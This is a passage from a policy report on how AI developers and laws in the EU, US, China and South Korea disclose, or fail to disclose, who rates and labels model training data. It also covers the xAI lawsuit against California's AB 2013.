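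The table below compares the InstructGPT paper with two accounts from September 2026: the description of training and crowd workers in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's public summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra.

| Subject | InstructGPT (2022) | Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | About 40 | Not given | Not given |
| Vendors | Upwork and Scale AI | Unnamed "data work platforms" | Unnamed vendors |
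| Selection | Screening test on sensitivity and harmful answers | Not given | "Experienced professionals" for some tasks |
| Demographics | Results of a voluntary survey | None | None |
| Work done | Writing example answers; ranking four to nine answers per prompt | Preference selection, safety evaluation, adversarial testing | Creating data for "a wide variety of tasks" |
| Amount of human data | 13,000 prompts with example answers and 33,000 with rankings | Not given | Not given |
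| Agreement between raters | 72.6% | Not given | Not given |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer documents. The InstructGPT paper presented a new training method to other researchers, who needed the details to judge it, while the newer documents accompany products. A survey of 40 contractors is also easier to run than a survey of a large workforce spread across several vendors. However, a company could still name its vendors or give the number of judgments.

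Anthropic's card also had room for the details it omits. It describes crowd workers in two sentences, but it has 27 pages on the model's welfare and about four more in the appendix on the questions Anthropic asked the model in welfare interviews. It has no equivalent list of the instructions that human raters received.

The passage states Anthropic's commitment to fair pay and worker wellness, but it doesn't define fair pay and refers readers to procurement contracts for the wellness standards. A worker would need to see a contract between two other parties to check whether a platform had broken those standards.

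The same card states that Claude usually replies in the user's language and that the quality of its answers varies by language. Anthropic also reports results on two multilingual tests. These disclosures give some information about how well the model performs in other languages, but not about whether speakers of those languages judged its answers during training. Mowshowitz's review suggests that the November card for Fable 5.2 added nothing on this.

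OpenAI's system cards have described training data in a stock sentence. The December 2025 version, in *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, lists public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that "users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This confirms that people contributed, but it puts customers who click a thumbs-up button, contractors who rank answers and OpenAI employees into a single category.

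The training summary for GPT-6 Astra is more informative because OpenAI had to fill in a form with set questions. OpenAI discloses that it used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. It generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, specialised internal models and models from other companies. It collected some data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model's release in the European Union.

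Yet the form allows vague answers. OpenAI ticked the highest range for every type of data, including more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. That range has no upper limit, so companies with 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens would tick the same box. Asked for a summary of the most relevant web domains, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" but names no domains. It describes its data as multilingual "with strong English coverage", whereas IBM gave percentages for its data to the Index.

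The only passage about people OpenAI engaged to produce data is under "Other sources of data". It says that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks, including data on real office work produced by experienced professionals. This suggests a shift towards specialists, at least for some tasks. The passage doesn't specify whether the data includes preference judgments, or who decides how the model should talk about religion, politics or family. The section on synthetic data covers models that generate examples, but doesn't specify whether any of them judged answers in place of human raters.

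OpenAI also states that the summary's data disclosures apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. If OpenAI counts GPT-6.2 among them, the form wouldn't show a change of vendors or raters between September and November.

Creators of public preference datasets, including Kirk and colleagues and the Community Alignment team, have published much more. Their work shows that fuller reporting is practical for pools of a few thousand people. They also had an incentive that AI companies lack, because other researchers will use a dataset only if they know how it was collected. Users can't learn from these reports who judged a commercial chatbot's answers unless its developer says that it trained on one of these datasets.

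### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index gives a broader view of the industry. Its researchers gather information on each company, score it on the 100 indicators, and discuss the scores with the company. Wan and colleagues describe how the first step changed between editions. In 2023 the researchers relied on what 10 companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. In 2025 they contacted 23 companies and scored 13, seven of which submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), using AI agents to help find documents and checking the results by hand.

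| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Public documents | Company reports | Company reports for 7, public documents for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Original 100 | Revised 100 |
| Mean score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The 2024 rise came largely from companies publishing new information in the reports they submitted, which they did for 16.6 indicators on average. If each of these disclosures earned a point, the mean without them would have been about 41, only slightly above the 2023 figure. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for roughly half of all their points. Companies evidently held a good deal of information that they were willing to release when asked.

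Wan and colleagues name the use of human labour as one of three areas where new information was concentrated in 2024. They explain, though, that several companies clarified that they used none to create training data, so some of the improvement on labour came from companies saying they had nothing to report. That is useful to know if it's true, but it also means that labour scores could rise without anybody learning more about any rater.

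### Why scores fell in 2025

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the web page of the Stanford University centre that hosts the project, explains that the researchers added new indicators and raised the standard for several others. A company that gave the same information in both years could therefore lose points, so the fall from 58 to 41 is not a simple measure of growing secrecy.

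The set of companies also changed. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, and the last two tied for the lowest score, at 14. Without them, the mean would have been 45.5, so they account for nearly 5 points of the 17-point fall.

Companies that appeared in both editions did score lower in the second, however. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. The stricter indicators applied to all six, so they can't easily explain why Meta lost half its score and Amazon hardly any. Some companies stopped disclosing facts they had previously published. Wan and colleagues give the example of AI21 Labs, which reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but none of these in 2025.

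Early leaders also fell in the rankings. Six companies appeared in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Among these, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023. By 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last, while AI21 Labs had risen from 25 points to 66. Companies can evidently drop a voluntary practice quickly, as OpenAI also did with its early surveys of its labellers.

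### Which companies disclose more?

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the Index's history, and disclosed six items that no other company did. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs formed the top group, which averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Wan and colleagues conclude from this spread that scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency, because industry-wide pressure would have brought the scores closer together.

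IBM's score is good evidence that a company can answer nearly all the questions. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google could do so with no more harm to their business, because IBM's models don't compete with the most capable ones and rivals may have less to gain from its methods. The three top scorers also sell mainly to businesses, but having business customers doesn't guarantee openness. Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as an enterprise company, landed in the middle group.

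A company can release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without disclosing much about how it trained the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test its behaviour, but the weights don't identify the people who judged its answers. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both release weights, scored 81 on average. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30, below the mean for all 13 companies. In 2023, developers of open models generally scored higher than other developers, often because they disclosed more about the data, labour and computing power used to build their models.

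These scores apply to models that the companies have since replaced. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists models including Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. A company may have disclosed more or less about its newer models, so Google's 2025 score doesn't show what its documents on Gemini 4 disclose.

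Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than the rest, probably in part because they could supply facts that outside researchers would never have found. But companies that value transparency are also more likely to fill in a long questionnaire, so the difference overstates the effect of taking part.

A company that publishes detailed documents for its own reasons can outscore one that answers the researchers' questions sparingly. OpenAI submitted a report and Anthropic did not, yet Anthropic disclosed enough to earn nearly every point that OpenAI earned, plus some that OpenAI did not. The only points that OpenAI alone earned were for indicators on rewards for people who report flaws in AI systems and on how long the company keeps data.

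Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing a ranking of rater disclosure might persuade the most secretive companies to release a few facts but have little effect beyond that.

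### How much do the scores reveal about raters?

A developer can score high on the Index while publishing almost nothing about who its raters were. The original indicators included a group on data labour. One of them, which *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses as an example, was whether the developer disclosed the wages it paid. In 2023, all 10 companies were opaque about data labour.

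In 2025 the researchers merged the labour questions into a group of 12 indicators on acquiring data, which also covers public, licensed and synthetic data. The remaining indicator on working conditions covers only pay, location and labour protections, so a company can earn the point, as IBM did, without giving any rater's age, gender, religion or first language.

The revised Index does examine other things that affect culture, including the languages in the training data. Companies disclose least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the economic effects of that use. They publish many more test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests, so a developer could report that its model did well on a test of cultural knowledge without revealing whether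 the questions were in the training data.

Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of these subjects, and propose that governments consider whether to require it.

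## What do laws require developers to disclose?

As of December 2026, none of the main AI disclosure laws in the European Union, the United States, China or South Korea requires developers to publish the demographics of their raters. Several require some information about training, and a few mention labelling. But most of the detail about labelling goes to regulators and covers how people label data more than who those people are.

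Shen and colleagues checked which facts about a data supply chain appear in California's training-data law, the EU's AI Act or the EU's data protection law. At least one of the three covers how a developer collected its data, whether people consented and whether the data was licensed. Shen and colleagues cite no law for the names of data vendors, the contracts with them, or details of who labelled the data and what they earned. They call this an inventory, not a deep legal analysis, and the EU's rules go slightly further than it suggests.

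### The EU's public summary of training data

The AI Act has the most detailed rules. They apply to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The Act calls the developers of these models "providers" and covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes the Act article by article in the version that has applied since 27 July 2026. *Article 53* gives providers of general-purpose models four duties:

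- Write technical documentation that covers training and testing, and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do.
- Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

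Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary.

Providers must write the summary on the standard form set out in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, from pretraining to alignment and fine-tuning, so it includes preference data. Human ratings belong in the section "Other sources of data", whose examples include datasets labelled by people working for the provider and human data from reinforcement learning. Providers that used such data must write a narrative description of it in a single box, which they must also use for any other data that fits no other section, such as digitised books. The box has no separate fields for the number of raters,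 their countries, their instructions or their pay.

The Commission expects providers to fill in the form accurately, comprehensively and in good faith, but it doesn't specify how much detail about labelling is enough. OpenAI, for example, refers only briefly to vendors and "experienced professionals" in its summary for GPT-6 Astra.

The section on synthetic data explicitly includes AI feedback, a point that the Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves open. Providers must name any model they used that is on the market and give some information about the others. They don't have to publish the principles that a judging model followed or estimate what share of the judgments it made.

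The closest any of these laws comes to public reporting of rater demographics is a field where providers should describe "national/regional or demographic specificities of the training data", but only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. A company could use this field to report that Americans supplied 80 per cent of its preference judgments. However, the wording seems to be aimed at the content of the data, and a company that had never asked its vendors where the raters lived could answer that the information wasn't readily available.

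One of the Commission's stated reasons for the summary is to let companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data, so that they can protect people from discrimination and respect "language and cultural diversity". The form gives much more space to copyright, though. Large providers must list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content, and explain how they respected website owners' objections to data mining. The form has no comparable list for raters or vendors.

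To protect trade secrets, the Commission doesn't require providers to disclose the exact mix of their data or precisely how they curate it and train their models. Providers report only the total amount of each type of data, in broad ranges. A provider can therefore complete the Commission's form without revealing whether people or models did most of the judging.

Providers must publish the summary by the day a model goes on the EU market. If they later train the model on new data that changes the summary, they must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Switching to a new vendor with raters in different countries might not require an update if the summary never named the old vendor or its raters' countries.

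These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes talks with providers as its first choice for resolving problems. If talks fail, it can demand information, fine the provider or have the model withdrawn.

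### What European regulators can request

The technical documentation contains more about training than the public summary does. *Annex XI* of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, lists its minimum contents. Providers must describe their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and what they designed the model to optimise for. They must also cover where the data came from, how they selected it, and how they looked for biases.

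Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe in detail, where applicable, their adversarial testing and adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. The annex doesn't mention raters or labelling, though a regulator could reasonably expect the description to cover RLHF.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have the same duties and must show that they meet them some other way. Rishi Bommasani, who had earlier led the proposal for standard transparency reports on AI models, was vice-chair of the group responsible for the code's transparency chapter.

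Signatories record their information in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. One entry covers how the provider obtained and selected its data, including "methods and resources used to annotate data". The form doesn't define "resources", which could mean workers, vendors or software. The entry's recommended 300 words must also cover testing data and the methods used to generate synthetic data, so a provider following that advice might have room for two or three sentences about raters.

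Another entry, on the training process, includes a sample answer in which a developer trains a model on "a dataset of human preferences" to align it with human values. The sample leaves out whose preferences they were, and a company that copied its level of detail would leave that out too.

The AI Office and national authorities can see the annotation entry only if they request it. They must give a legal basis and a purpose, and can request only what is strictly necessary for their work. Companies that build on the model don't receive this entry. For example, the provider wouldn't have to tell a company making a counselling app for Portuguese teenagers whether any Portuguese speakers had judged the model's advice on family conflict.

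The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit, helped draft the code and criticised the result. *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* argues that open text boxes let companies give very little information and that the documentation should be public. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing it, though some have, including Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. The ODI also wants providers to name the organisations that annotated their data and give details of the human work involved. These could include demographics, although the ODI doesn't specifically request them.

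### Labelling in high-risk systems

The AI Act has stricter data rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets credit. Article 10 requires providers to properly manage steps such as annotation, labelling and aggregation. They must also examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and state their assumptions about what the data measures. Annex IV requires their technical documentation to describe the labelling procedures where relevant.

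Article 10 also requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, including of the people on whom the provider intends to use it, and to take account of the geographical and behavioural setting. These requirements mainly concern the people the data describes, rather than the people who rate it. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on 50,000 job applications that ten recruiters have marked as strong or weak. The company must ensure that the applications represent the people who will apply. It has no explicit duty to make the recruiters representative, even though the tool learns what counts as a strong application from their opinions.

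The duty to look for bias might still lead a careful company to compare the recruiters' judgments. If it did, the results would go into documentation for regulators and the bodies that assess these systems, but the public wouldn't see them.

These rules don't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for those classed as high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as lifts. It left the duties in Article 53 unchanged.

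It also added an article on sensitive personal data, which in EU law includes ethnicity, religion and political opinions. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers of other systems and models may also use it for this purpose if the bias is likely to endanger people or lead to discrimination. This might help a developer compare ratings by the raters' religion. But the developer must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it after correcting the bias. The article does not require developers to make such comparisons.

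An ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system just because people ask it for advice, so the stricter labelling rules would not cover most of the training that shapes how it talks about religion, family or politics. The rules could apply if a company turned the same model into a hiring tool. The company would then need labelling information from the model's original developer, which might not have kept it.

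### State laws and federal purchasing in the United States

California's AB 2013 requires public disclosure from a wider group of developers than the state's better-known law on frontier models. AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers companies that offer Californians a generative AI system released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, with a few exceptions, such as systems for national security. It sets no minimum company size, so a start-up that fine-tunes an open model may have to comply, just as OpenAI does.

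Developers must post a summary of their training datasets on their websites, covering 12 subjects. These include the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted work. Developers must also explain how they cleaned or processed the data and say whether they used synthetic data. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it appears to cover preference data.

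AB 2013 refers to labelling once, when it requires developers to describe "the types of labels used" in a labelled dataset. A company could answer that its labels recorded which of two responses was better, without mentioning who chose. The law has no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices.

The state's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on the same day. Center Forward (2026), a US policy organisation, describes it as the most comprehensive state AI law of its time. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and a summary of their risk assessments for each new model. The attorney general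 can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires developers to disclose little about how they trained a model. The report that comes with each release must list the model's supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A company could list 40 languages without disclosing that all its raters worked in English. This omission fits the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks by trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving government the power to verify their claims.

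Other states have copied this approach. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar framework in S.B. 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups these laws with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. This consensus doesn't extend to reporting on raters. Its opponents include the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that put the RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten" list.

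Federal purchasing rules have more to do with a model's values. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That December, the White House budget office told agencies what to request from vendors. The basic list includes an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way for them to report bad answers. Agencies that need more can request information on pretraining, post-training, and tests for bias.

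These rules turn the voluntary model card into something a company may need to win a contract. But like any other model card, it can omit information about raters, and the agency doesn't have to publish what it receives. Under the president's order, agencies should also avoid requiring sensitive technical data where practicable. An agency could ask who judged a model's answers to political questions, which would be a sensible way to investigate neutrality, but the guidance doesn't require it to. If a vendor breaks the neutrality terms, the government can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

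### China and South Korea

China regulates labelling more directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Developers who use people to label data must write clear and specific labelling rules, train the labellers, and check samples of their work. When regulators inspect a company, it must explain its labelling rules and the source, scale and types of its training data. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation.

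The company doesn't have to publish any of this or report the raters' backgrounds. The Measures also require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Under labelling rules written to meet that requirement, raters would apply an official standard instead of their own preferences. In Coyne's terms, they would be an extension of the authorities as well as of the company, and their backgrounds would matter less than the rules, which regulators can see.

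South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and loans, to have a plan for explaining the system's results to users, as far as technically feasible. The explanation should include an outline of the training data, but the Act does not specifically require companies to describe the people who labelled the data. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

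The table compares the rules. "Regulators" includes bodies that assess high-risk systems on their behalf. The entry on annotation in the EU's technical documentation comes from the voluntary code.

| Rule | Who must comply | Information about training | Information about raters | Who sees it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Providers of general-purpose models | Types, sources and rough amounts of data | A narrative about human-labelled data | The public | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
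| EU technical documentation | The same, except most open-source providers | Methods, design choices, selection of data | "Methods and resources" for annotation | Regulators, on request | As above |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Methods, datasets, checks for bias | Labelling procedures | Regulators | 3% of turnover or €15 million, usually whichever is higher |
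| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered in California | Dataset summary on 12 subjects | Types of labels | The public | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Very little; mainly risks and safeguards | None | Mostly the public | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Very little; mainly risks and safeguards | None | The public and regulators | $1 million, then $3 million |
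| US federal purchasing rules | Vendors of language models to agencies | Model card or similar; more on request | None specified | The agency | Loss of the contract and removal costs |
| China's Interim Measures | Public generative AI services | Source, scale and types of data | Labelling rules | Regulators | Suspension of the service |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Providers of high-impact AI | Outline of the data | None | Users | 30 million won |

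Only the EU's public summary and AB 2013 require developers to tell the public anything about human labelling. A company could comply with both without naming any of the countries where its raters live.

### Proposals that would go further

One of the broader US proposals comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. In *AI Transparency*, Burtell and Mahmood (2026) argue that Americans should be able to find out what values companies build into their models. They want Congress to make the largest developers publish a "system specification" with four parts: the training objectives and intended values, how the company aligns the model with those values, its known limitations, and the changes made after pretraining that shape its answers. Developers would also have to publish safety plans, test results and serious security incidents. Burtell and Mahmood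 expect customers to switch to models they prefer, and courts to use the documents in cases such as defamation. They don't want the government to choose the values.

Burtell and Mahmood also complain about raters. Their brief says that companies outsource human feedback to firms that employ "foreign labor (such as Nigerians)" and college students, and that these workers' biases become permanent features of the models. They don't support this with a comparison of models trained by different raters. They do cite tests in which 23 of 24 language models leaned left, but such tests measure finished models and can't identify which stage of training caused the lean. They themselves name two other possible causes, the selection of pretraining data and the hidden instructions that developers give to chatbots.

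Despite this complaint, the brief's recommendations don't include the raters' nationalities, education or politics, though the fourth part of the specification might cover raters if Congress defined it broadly. The brief is also inconsistent about pretraining, because its opening summary calls for companies to disclose the sources of their training data but its detailed recommendations don't.

A rater report would be useful both to people who think raters are too Western and to people who think too few are American, since both would need to know the raters' countries, their shares of the labels and the instructions they followed. The idea could therefore win support from both left and right. But publishing the figures would also create pressure in opposite directions, and a US company might respond by hiring fewer foreign raters instead of more.

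DiMolfetta (2026) reports in Defense One that an October plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would give the federal government a closer look at how AI is used to build new models. These uses include writing code, generating training data, and AI feedback, in which models judge outputs. Officials could learn how much of the judging models do if the plan's reports covered AI feedback, but not if they covered only automated research.

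A bill pending in Congress covers incidents rather than training. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in June. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would decide which models to cover and have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders. Consistently giving advice suited to only one culture would probably not count as an incident.

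Federal action could also remove existing disclosure rules. In 2025, some Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, on the blog Schneier on Security, reports that 17 Republican governors objected and that the proposal failed in a nearly unanimous vote, but that its supporters revived it later that year. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

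An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. A national standard could replace AB 2013 with fuller disclosure requirements that also cover raters, or with narrower ones that cover only catastrophic risks. In either case, American companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU would still have to publish the European summary.

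## What are the objections from trade secrecy, free speech and privacy?

California's AB 2013 requires much less than a full report on raters would. Yet xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block it three days before it took effect. The company argues that the law destroys its trade secrets and forces it to speak. A law requiring companies to disclose rater demographics would face both arguments. It would also raise a privacy objection, because raters may not want anyone to collect or publish facts about their religion or politics.

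### What is worth keeping secret?

In California, information is a trade secret if its owner has tried to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims this protection for the sources and sizes of the company's datasets and its methods of cleaning them. In its example, many developers train on court websites, but one that also finds less obvious sources, or assembles a collection of lawyers' briefs, may build a better legal model. If that developer had to name its sources, competitors could get them too. A rival that learned how xAI mixes public and private data, or text and images, could also copy the mixture without paying for the experiments behind it.

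Some parts of a rater report could be valuable to competitors. A developer may spend years finding instructions that make raters reward clear answers instead of merely long ones, and a competitor could quickly copy them. If the developer named a vendor that supplies good physicians, rivals could hire the same physicians. Even the number of judgments by subject might reveal the developer's plans. For example, 50,000 judgments by Japanese tax accountants would suggest a new product for Japan.

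Broad demographic totals are much less useful to competitors. Knowing that Indian raters supplied 24 per cent of the labels doesn't let a rival reproduce any of their judgments. In 2022 OpenAI published its labellers' ethnicities, approximate number and vendors, which suggests that it saw little danger in it. Where totals would help a competitor, a law could group professions together and require the report only once the model is on sale.

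PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in California, accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but wanted specifics about xAI's. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and it had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. A developer that objected to a rater report would probably also have to show which facts would help a competitor, and how.

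Trade secrecy objections can weaken a law long before a court hears a case. According to Shen and colleagues, critics complained that AB 2013 used vague terms and gave trade secrets too little protection. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", and later let developers give the number of data points in general ranges. Google then posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues found that none of the disclosures by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. For rater disclosure, requiring a few precise fields with little commercial value would probably work better than requiring a broad summary.

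A state may be able to require the disclosure of a trade secret. But the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. xAI argues that publication destroys this property completely, because competitors can't forget what they have read.

The main recent precedent on the other side is *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Oregon and other western states. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report pricing information, which the state then publishes. According to inversecondemnation, a blog on property law, the state withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release, and it has never released any. The court rejected the manufacturers'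 claim, partly because they could not expect absolute protection for trade secrets in Oregon. In February 2026, PhRMA (2026), the manufacturers' association, asked the Supreme Court to consider whether companies in "highly regulated" industries lack such expectations altogether.

AI developers can argue that their situation is different. xAI started building its models in 2023, before AB 2013 was introduced, and the law applies to models released since 2022. The law also gives companies no way to mark information as confidential. A law on raters could avoid both problems by covering only future training and letting companies request confidentiality for particular fields.

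### The investor's case for a short label

Reporting also costs money. In *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that companies facing penalties for errors must pay people to check every disclosure. A large company already has lawyers and policy staff, but a start-up may have no lawyer and could face different rules in every state. Perault warns that the cost would help large companies dominate the market.

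Perault proposes a brief fact sheet with the model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, the location of the company's headquarters, links to its terms of service, and perhaps scores on standard tests. Only developers of base models would have to publish it, so start-ups that fine-tune someone else's model would be exempt. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in lighter rules. Large companies do have more resources than small ones, but Perault doesn't estimate what any disclosure would cost.

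The label includes the company's headquarters because some people may want a model more likely to reflect their "cultural preferences". But a company's location is a poor guide to who judged its model's answers. Although OpenAI is based in San Francisco, more than half of the InstructGPT contractors who answered its survey were Southeast Asian. Users would learn more about this from one extra line listing the countries where most of the labeling was done, and the label would still be short.

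Exempting companies that fine-tune models would leave some raters unreported. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open model and hires 30 people to judge the model's advice on marriage. The original developer knows nothing about those raters, so only the start-up can describe them. A law could require each company to report on the raters it hired, with a simpler form for small companies or an exemption below a certain revenue.

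### How US courts treat compelled disclosure

The First Amendment protects a company's choice to stay silent as well as to speak. When a law requires a company to publish something, courts generally apply one of three tests, of which strict scrutiny is the hardest for a state to pass.

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | The requirement reasonably serves a legitimate interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
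| *Central Hudson* | Other rules on commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a lenient test and let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" terms to mention that clients who lost might still owe court costs. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that test. California had required some pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own and because abortion was a controversial subject.

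*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) involved a law closer to AI disclosure. California had required social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderated content. As Perault recounts, the Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement because it made companies express views on politically fraught topics, not just describe the terms of a transaction. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a rule requiring companies to assess how their products might expose children to harmful material. The assessments would have gone only to the government, but the court held that the First Amendment still applied.

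The *Stolfi* decision is more favourable to disclosure. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a legal commentary from Part of the Appeal, takes it to mean that speech can count as commercial if it gives people information about a transaction, even if it doesn't propose one. The commentary also concludes that a duty to report to the government receives strict scrutiny only if it requires a political or ideological statement. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part, arguing that requiring drug companies to disclose their pricing strategy compelled non-commercial speech.

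### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI filed its complaint on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary of its training data the next day. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continued. It made three claims: that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels its speech and is too vague.

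On free speech, xAI argues that AB 2013 favours some viewpoints. It cites the law's exemptions for security, aviation and defence models, and a legislative analysis that mentions identifying and mitigating "biases". The company also says that customers care how well a model works, which its model cards already describe, and that only competitors would benefit from a list of datasets.

Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the reasoning on speech and vagueness. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, since the disclosures it requires can help people choose between models. Some customers might avoid a model because they think its data is politically biased, but they are entitled to do that. Bernal found no sign in the statute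 that California was trying to influence models' output.

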